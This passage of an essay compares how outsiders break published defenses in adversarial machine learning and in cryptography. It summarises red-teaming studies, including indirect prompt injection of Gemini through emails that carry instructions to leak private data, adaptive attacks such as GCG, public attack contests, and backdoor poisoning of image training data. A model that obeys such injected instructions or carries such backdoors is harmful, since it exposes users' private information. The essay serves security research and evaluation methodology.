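The simplest explanation is that attackers don't need permission. The designers of all thirteen defenses in the survey by Tramèr and colleagues had released their code or supplied it on request. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini, the sole author, broke a defense from a leading security conference by directing GPT-4 to write all the attack code.

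This can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and colleagues didn't look for partners even when materials were missing. One of the nine defenses they tested had no official code, so they wrote their own version. Another had no released models and some undocumented settings, and their copy was only 34.5% accurate in a test where the original paper reported 50%. They ran a third on batches of 50 pictures instead of 512 to save computing power, and admit that this may have weakened it. Working with the designers could have removed all three doubts.

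Attackers can also lose some independence by writing a joint paper. The abstract of the SHIELD re-test reports that an attacker could force a chosen wrong label 64.3% of the time, and that training the models differently reduced this to 48.9%. It omits the 17 pictures out of 1,000. The rate for chosen labels is worth reporting, since forcing one particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error, but an outside critic would probably have put the 17 in the abstract.

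Working with an attacker is riskier for the defender before submission than after publication. If the attacker breaks the defense before submission, the defender may have no paper to submit. After publication, a joint re-test can give the designers a second paper, as it did for SHIELD's designers. Some collaboration probably goes unreported, because a researcher who asks a colleague to attack a new idea, and drops the idea when the attack succeeds, usually publishes nothing.

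Deadlines may also prevent joint work before submission, because some defenses are very slow to test. The nine that Croce and colleagues examined took 2 to 518 times as long to classify a picture as the same model did without the defense. But deadlines can't explain why the two sides rarely work together afterwards, when years may pass before anyone seriously attacks a published defense.

Security researchers also have a custom of warning a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, but the custom doesn't require them to write a paper with the maker. Tramèr and colleagues say they contacted designers "in the spirit of responsible disclosure".

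Some researchers work on both attacks and defenses. Nicolas Papernot helped write the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues after Carlini had broken one of his defenses. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues, also helped design StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two of the twelve language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Chawin Sitawarin worked on both StruQ and the paper that broke it. Carlini and Florian Tramèr have also helped design a defense against attacks on language models. Since researchers switch roles from one paper to the next, hostility is a poor explanation for the lack of joint tests.

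The last explanation is that people who attack their own defense have little reason to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both broke defenses with existing tools, so the designers could in principle have done the same. But inexperience would also explain why they didn't, and even experts make mistakes. Fort, who had a good reason to look for errors, found a bug that four authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, had missed in their own attack.

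Of the five reasons, the most convincing seem to be that attackers don't need permission and that working together before publication is risky for the defender. Together they explain why attackers usually work alone and after publication. Nobody appears to have asked a large group of attackers and defenders for their reasons, so this is still a guess.

### Challenges and contests

Defenders can get some benefits of collaboration by inviting attacks. In 2017 Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which developed the standard form of adversarial training, released trained models and challenged anyone to attack them. Public leaderboards showed which attacks did best. The challenge gave attackers a fixed target and a reason to try, but designers who doubt their own defense are unlikely to issue one.

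The same year, the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) held a competition between attacks and defenses. Teams submitted them as programs and the organizers ran them against each other, so the attackers could not study the final defenses and adapt to them. A version of the random resizing and padding defense came second, months before Athalye and colleagues broke the published method.

More recent contests ask people to attack language models. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%.

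This comparison doesn't show that one person is better than the program, because so many people took part. If each of n people independently has a probability p of beating a defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 500 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of breaking a defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. A defense could therefore stop nearly everyone and still lose the contest. The weaker defenses here probably failed against more than a few people, since participants found 265 successful attacks on one of them, although one person may have submitted several.

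*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) also reports how many participants succeeded in another contest. Nearly everyone solved the first task, but only about a third solved the last. For a company worried about casual misuse, these success rates are more useful than knowing that somebody succeeded. They are less useful for judging the risk from a determined criminal, who may have more skill and time than most participants.

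Companies invite outside testers to attack models before release. These testers can see systems that the public can't, but the company decides whom to invite, what to show them and how long they have. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defense in the system. Otherwise, a tester may fail only because the company kept the design secret.

### Google's attackers and defenders

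A company can also employ both sides. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team attacked and defended Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini can read a user's email and calendar and act on what it finds. An outsider can exploit this by sending the user an email that contains instructions for the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In the tests, the attacker tried to make Gemini send out private information, such as an invented passport number.

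The team tried three automated attacks on each of eight defenses, first preparing them on an undefended model and then adapting them to the defense itself. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the one prepared on the undefended model. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defense gave it misleading feedback while remaining vulnerable to attacks prepared on another model. A careful tester therefore has to try both kinds and report the stronger result.

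Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. A set of attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that version but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. When they prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests and 94.6% of the calendar tests, compared with 99.8% and 100% for the best attacks on Gemini 2.0.

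The reported reduction of about 47% is the average fall in percentage points across three attacks and two tasks, from about 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best of the three attacks, and on the calendar task the best attack lost only 5.4 points.

An in-house team has a stronger motive to attack its own defense than most academic authors do, because the product will face real criminals. The team can also test a model before release and use what it learns to train the next one. Half of the report's 14 authors went on to work with Nasr on the attacks that broke twelve defenses, including Google's commercial filter, Model Armor.

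However, Google also decided what to publish. The report covers two of the many functions the team tested and says they are representative, but outsiders can't check this. The team also tested Gemini without the public product's additional protections, so the success rates don't show how often an attack would work on an ordinary user.

### When would a joint test help?

Attackers and defenders gain little from designing the test together when the defense is for an image classifier and has a clear threat model. One successful attack within the permitted limits is enough to show that the defense fails, and a short program can check whether the attack stayed within those limits. After their first bug, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures from one of their attacks and used a separate program to test them against the original defense. The defender can help by checking the attack, as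 Fort did, without becoming a co-author.

Language models are different because the two sides may disagree about what a defense is supposed to achieve. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. Shi and colleagues don't expect training to make a model immune, but think making attacks harder and more expensive is still useful. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to prepare. If a defense raised that to $10,000, one side could call it broken and the other a success, even if they agreed on every measurement.

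Attackers and defenders may also disagree about what the attacker knows. MELON, one of the twelve defenses, relies partly on a hidden instruction. The automated attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge. MELON's designers could reasonably want both figures published.

Even an attack's success can be hard to define. Researchers can easily check whether a model sent a passport number to the wrong address, but it is harder to decide whether a long answer is harmful. They often use another language model to make that decision, but an attack can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

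The two sides could settle these matters before the test, much as the Cogitate theorists fixed their predictions in advance. An agreement might look like this:

| What to settle | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Freeze the defense before the attackers start, and treat any later fix as a new round |
| The attacker's knowledge | Give attackers the full design, and add a second test with less information if the designers rely on secrecy |
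| The budget | Report results at several levels of computing, queries to the model and hours of human work |
| Success | Use an observable action where possible; otherwise, have people judge the answers without knowing which system produced them |
| The strength of the attack | Require the attack to work first on a system with a known weakness |
| Ordinary use | Limit how many harmless requests the defense may block |
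| The main result | Give the figure for the strongest attack beside any average |
| Publication | Publish whatever the result, and let either side publish alone if the other withdraws |

Freezing the defense matters because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, the final adaptive attack is like a model's last evaluation on test data. If the designers change the defense in response, that attack no longer counts as the final test, and they need another.

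The rule about the attack's strength keeps readers from believing a defense works when the attack was too weak to test it. Zhang and colleagues modified the classifier in Fort's defense so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the permitted limits. The attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the unmodified defense were weak evidence that the defense was robust.

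Without a limit on blocked requests, a defense could stop every attack by refusing every request. Google set one of its filters to flag 1% of harmless material, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of Google's most effective defenses was to instruct Gemini not to reveal private information, but a user may sometimes want the model to share it with someone they trust.

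The budget would probably be the hardest point to negotiate, because designers benefit from a small one and attackers from a large one. Reporting success at several budgets reduces the conflict, since neither side has to accept the other's limit as the only pass mark. It also makes clear that a defense that survives 1,000 hours of human effort may still fail after 1,001, which matters because criminals won't stop at the agreed limit.

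## Why did breaking become routine in adversarial robustness and not in most sciences?

People who attack machine learning defenses rarely ask permission, and other researchers in the field treat this as normal. At least five explanations are plausible, and they differ on where else we should expect outsiders to refute published work often.

One explanation is that security researchers brought their norms from cryptography, the study of secure communication, where people expect others to attack whatever they publish. If so, refutations should be common wherever security researchers are active and rarer elsewhere. Another explanation is that anyone can download a defense's code and attack it, in which case refutations should be common in every field whose researchers share their materials.

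The form of the claim may also matter, since a single permitted attack can refute a defense. If so, researchers should refute claims about every case far more often than claims about averages, even within one field. If professional reward is the main cause, refutations should be most common where they lead to publications, prizes and jobs. If critics in other fields hold back mainly for fear of accusing colleagues, they should be as active as attackers whenever a check implies no wrongdoing.

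### How cryptographers test each other's work

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who accept this principle can publish their methods in full, and they can't dismiss an attack on the grounds that the attacker knew how the system worked.

Cryptographers also have real enemies, who may find a weakness before any colleague does. MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, came out in 1992, and researchers took 12 years to publicly break its central security claim. In 2012, security researchers announced that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 since at least 2010. Flame's makers used an unpublished variant of the attack, according to *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024).

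Since the 1970s, cryptographers have chosen several important standards through public competitions. NIST's competition for AES, now one of the most widely used ciphers, began in 1998 with 15 submissions. Other cryptographers broke five of them within a year, and NIST announced the winner after 28 months. Designers in a competition have a reason to attack rival submissions, since each break improves their own chances. Breaks also have consequences, because the organizers can drop a broken design.

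Daniel Bernstein, who has submitted designs to several competitions, also organized one called CAESAR. He told submitters to answer published criticism promptly and publicly, and warned that anyone who privately lobbied the selection committee should expect to be disqualified.

About half of the systems cryptographers propose can still turn out to be insecure. In 2017 NIST posted 69 complete submissions for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) found that other researchers had broken 33 of them by November 2023. Bernstein counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, and he treated doubtful cases as unbroken. Attackers had demonstrated at least 19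 of the breaks, and most of the others relied on estimates of how much computation an attack would need.

### The break of SIKE

The best-known failure was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It used a 2011 scheme called SIDH, in which the secrets are maps between mathematical curves. SIKE's messages were small, Cloudflare and Google had tested it in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed".

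On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its process 25 days earlier, according to the slides for their 2023 talk of the same name. SIDH requires the two computers to exchange extra information about their secret maps, and the attack used this information to recover a secret key.

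The same day, a user named Doge Protocol (2022) announced the attack on the public forum for NIST's process, in a thread titled *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The original program took about 62 minutes to break the smallest version of SIKE on a single processor core, and a revised one took about ten.

Two days later, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland prepared a live demonstration of the attack on a simplified SIKE challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The attack took less than five minutes, according to his slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022). Breaking the largest version of SIKE took about 20 hours at first, but other researchers reduced this to 11 seconds.

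SIDH survived for 11 years because nobody had published the right idea, although some cryptographers had warned that the scheme looked risky. The attack needed no special hardware, so a lack of computing power hadn't delayed it. Easy access lets other people check a break within days, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one quickly.

### From ciphers to classifiers

David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, is one link between cryptography and machine learning. During the AES competition, he and his colleagues compared the speed of the submissions. He later supervised Nicholas Carlini's doctorate, and in 2017 the two published their attack on ten detectors of adversarial examples at a workshop on AI and security. The next year, they and Anish Athalye published a paper on obfuscated gradients at ICML, a machine learning conference.

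They and other security researchers also brought the idea of a threat model. The 2019 guide that Carlini helped write applies Kerckhoffs's principle to defenses, and Nasr and colleagues still cite Kerckhoffs's 1883 article in their attack on language model defenses.

The habit of breaking defenses could have spread this way, but machine learning researchers may not have needed cryptographers to teach it to them. Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, work mainly in machine learning. They may have learned the habit from security researchers, or they may have noticed on their own that published accuracies were too high.

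Attackers of image classifiers could also automate more of their work than cryptographers could. Nasr and colleagues point out that people find most good attacks on security systems through ingenuity, with software as an aid. But for image classifiers, simple programs such as PGD found adversarial examples far better than any person could. An attacker still had to adapt the program to each defense, but didn't need a new piece of mathematics each time, whereas Castryck and Decru needed one to break SIKE.

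### Six fields compared

The entries in this table are rough judgments, since no common measure of refutation exists across these fields.

| Field | Norms from cryptography? | Cheap access? | Can one counterexample settle it? | Is refutation rewarded? | Is it free of accusation? | How common is outside refutation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common, at least for designs in competitions |
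| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, for large breaks | Yes | Common for prominent defenses |
| The rest of machine learning | Mostly not | Often, except for the largest models | Seldom | A little | Usually | Apparently rare |
| Economics with data mandates | No | Yes for reanalysis, no for new data | Only for plain mistakes | Sometimes | Usually | Rare, but growing |
| Psychology | No | Sometimes | Only for impossible numbers | A little | Yes for replications, often not for forensic checks | Occasional, often through large projects |
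| Biomedicine | No | Yes for published images, no for experiments | Only for images and numbers | A little | Often not for image checks | Many complaints about images, few repeated experiments |

The most informative comparison is with the rest of machine learning. Its researchers publish at the same conferences as adversarial robustness researchers, and many release their code. Yet people who want these conferences to publish more refutations complain that critics get little reward or attention. If easy access to code were enough to make refutations routine, they would be common throughout machine learning.

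Fear of making an accusation doesn't explain the difference either. Accusations make criticism more dangerous, but removing that danger doesn't seem to produce many critics. Jordan found that a new optimizer had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He could explain the problem without accusing anyone, but he never wrote a paper about it. By contrast, image sleuths in biomedicine report thousands of suspicious figures despite insults and lawsuits.

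The form of the claim fits this row better. A typical machine learning paper reports that a new method beats an old one on average. To refute that, a critic has to tune both methods fairly and run them several times, because one picture can't disprove an average. Even then, the authors can dispute what counts as fair, as the two sides did over deworming.

Within machine learning, outsiders have also repeatedly broken other methods meant to provide security. Nasr and colleagues list defenses against poisoned training data, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and protections for the people whose data a model learned from. One good attack can disprove any of these security claims. But these methods attract security researchers, so the pattern supports the explanation from tradition just as well. The two explanations lead to nearly the same predictions across the table, and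 six fields are too few to tell which is right.

Professional reward is hard to test as an explanation because researchers reward what their field already values. ICML gave an award to the paper on obfuscated gradients, but its reviewers may already have believed that breaking defenses matters. In economics, editors prefer replications that overturn a result to those that confirm it. Even so, fewer than 1% of papers in the top 50 journals from 2010 to 2020 were replications, according to Brodeur and colleagues. The editors' preference does little to encourage refutation if journals seldom publish replications.

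Economics also shows that access and willing critics may not be enough without an organizer. Many journals already required authors to share data when 70 people came to the first replication game in Oslo. Brodeur and colleagues say that every institution they have worked with approached them first. Many economists apparently wanted to check papers but needed someone to supply a team, a date and a way to publish the report.

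### Backdoor defenses

A closer test of the explanation from tradition would compare people from different backgrounds who study the same problem. Research on backdoors nearly allows this comparison. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a model's training, for example by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures and labeling them all as cats. The finished model works normally except on pictures with the patch.

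*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences. About 80% provided code. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

Stricter norms among security researchers could explain the gap. However, only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, compared with 133 from AI conferences, so a standard 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about −4 to 28 percentage points. Security conferences may also attract authors who were already more careful.

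The 58% counts tests by the defenses' own authors, so it doesn't measure how many defenses outsiders have attacked. It also conflicts with the review's introduction, which says that authors "almost never" test their defenses against attackers who know how the defenses work. Many of the tests may have been too weak to take seriously. Abad and colleagues don't say so, but they do warn that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defense works.

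Other findings in the review are clearer reasons for doubt. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many authors also reused old attacks, and the newest of the five most common came out in 2021.

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defenses against five existing attacks, using several kinds of model and three sets of pictures. On handwritten digits, one of the best defenses kept about 99% accuracy on normal pictures and let fewer than 10% of attacks succeed. On ImageNet-1K, only one of the defenses that ran successfully stopped the attacks without ruining the model's accuracy.

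Most of these results are not breaks in the strict sense, because a defense's authors may never have claimed that it would work on ImageNet-1K. But they show that published success on small images does not reliably predict success on larger ones. They also show that an outsider can learn a lot without inventing a new attack, provided that the code runs. The successful experiments still took more than 170 days of computing.

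### Has testing become worse?

Language models offer another test of whether tradition explains why breaking became routine, because many people began building defenses for them after the lessons about image classifiers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that most authors now test such defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, or run a general attack program without adapting it. They called testing "strictly worse" in this respect than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

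This is an expert judgment, since they did not count how many authors tested their defenses properly in each period. The comparison with a decade earlier also seems too harsh, because Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defense papers in 2017 included adaptive attacks. A decline since 2020, when nearly all defense papers included one, is more plausible.

The decline would fit the explanation from tradition if newcomers had never learned the old norms, but testing has also become harder. An attacker can change an image smoothly, but attacking a language model means choosing among separate words, and a small change in wording can have unpredictable effects. GCG, a common automated attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens, and the result may still be worse than what an expert could write by hand. Authors may therefore use weak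 tests because strong ones require so much computation and are unreliable, even if they know the norms.

### Who does the breaking?

"Routine" may also be too strong a word for adversarial robustness. Nobody seems to have counted how many people write most of the breaks, but of the seven papers already described that each examined at least nine image or language model defenses, Carlini co-wrote four and Francesco Croce was the first author of two. These are mostly well-known papers, so they probably make the group of attackers look smaller than it is, but they still suggest that the field depends heavily on a few people.

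Coverage is also hard to measure. Together, the seven papers tested fewer than 100 defenses, counting each paper in Croce and Hein's survey once. They may have tested some defenses more than once. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues refer to thousands of papers on adversarial examples in computer vision, although these include attacks as well as defenses.

*AutoAdvExBench* gives another rough indication of how often outsiders break defenses. It counts more than thirty broken defenses, and 211 defenses with public code. If all the broken ones were among the 211, outsiders would have broken about one in seven. But the two counts come from different lists, and nobody knows how many of the other defenses survived an attack. Automatic testing for the RobustBench leaderboard covers more defenses but doesn't adapt the attack to each one.

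A prominent defense is likely to be attacked, while an obscure one may never get any attention. The same may be true in cryptography. Bernstein argues that few people are able and willing to analyze ciphers in public, and that competitions attract critics but also create new designs. They may therefore not increase the scrutiny each design gets. NESSIE, a European cryptography project, thought that the effort spent on the security of the five AES finalists had been very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES, an earlier standard.

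NIST's post-quantum cryptography process shows how attention from researchers could affect the apparent failure rate. After the first round, 48 of the 69 submissions were unbroken, and NIST kept 28. By November 2023, researchers had broken ten of those 28, but only two of the 20 that NIST dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random selection would have less than a 1% chance of doing so badly, but the true chance is higher because some of the breaks were related.

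He suggests that NIST may have favored fast designs and that fast designs may be less secure. But cryptographers also had much less reason to attack the 20 designs that NIST had dropped. If most cryptographers stopped trying to break those designs, the low failure rate is weak evidence that the designs were secure.

### Did breaking produce better defenses?

Breaking can improve the methods people use even if new proposals remain as weak as before. Cryptographers still submit many designs that others quickly break, but competitions remove those designs before they become standards. On his website, *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein writes that the AES competition greatly increased confidence in some ciphers. None of the ciphers selected in the CAESAR competition publicly failed in the 59 months after it ended.

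Surviving for a while is still no guarantee. If p(M) is the chance that somebody publicly breaks a new design within M months, and p(∞) is the chance that anybody ever will, a design that is unbroken after M months will eventually fail with probability

$$\frac{p(\infty)-p(M)}{1-p(M)}$$

In NIST's process, researchers had broken 21 of the 69 submissions by the end of the first round and 33 by November 2023. Substituting 33/69 for p(∞) in the formula gives 12/48, or 25%. This is a lower bound, because attackers may break more of the remaining designs. A cipher that goes unbroken for a year deserves more trust than a new one, but it may still be broken later.

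Machine learning has no comparable process that turns breaks into decisions about which defenses to use. Attackers did change how researchers test image defenses. Adaptive attacks became normal, and AutoAttack gave authors a common minimum test. The breaks also showed which approaches deserved more work. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only kind of adversarial training that has given meaningful robustness finds new attacks throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set.

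But designers of language model defenses repeated an old mistake by training models on collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke three such defenses and compared them with early image defenses that failed for the same reason. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues could still fool commercial models with basic image attacks. Breaking defenses has therefore improved specialists' knowledge more clearly than it has improved the products people use.

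The breaks may still have been useful, because without them researchers might believe they had already solved robust image recognition, which may be a harder problem than building a good cipher. Tracking the best accuracy under the same threat model over many years would be a fairer test of progress than counting failed defenses.

### The case for slower scrutiny

Fast refutation suits adversarial robustness partly because other people can check an attack quickly. A psychologist who fails to replicate an experiment has a less certain result. Suppose that 80% of the effects psychologists try to replicate are real, and that a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. Among 100 replications, 16 will miss a real effect and 19 will correctly find nothing. So 16 of the 35 failures, about 46%, will involve real effects.

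If a second independent replication also failed, the chance that the effect was real would fall to about 15%. Waiting for that second study would therefore prevent many false alarms, while announcing the first failure immediately could damage the reputation of a sound paper and its authors. The assumed 80% is generous for some fields, but replications can also fail for reasons this calculation leaves out, such as differences between the participants.

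Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their one-day format may not suit fields where researchers need months to repeat an experiment. A faster schedule in those fields might just produce more careless replications.

But this argument doesn't justify slow responses to problems that are easy to verify. Nobody needs a second experiment to confirm that a spreadsheet formula leaves out five countries, or that two supposedly different blots are the same image. Editors may still delay to protect the journal's reputation, which is one reason Brodeur and colleagues publish their teams' reports as preprints first.
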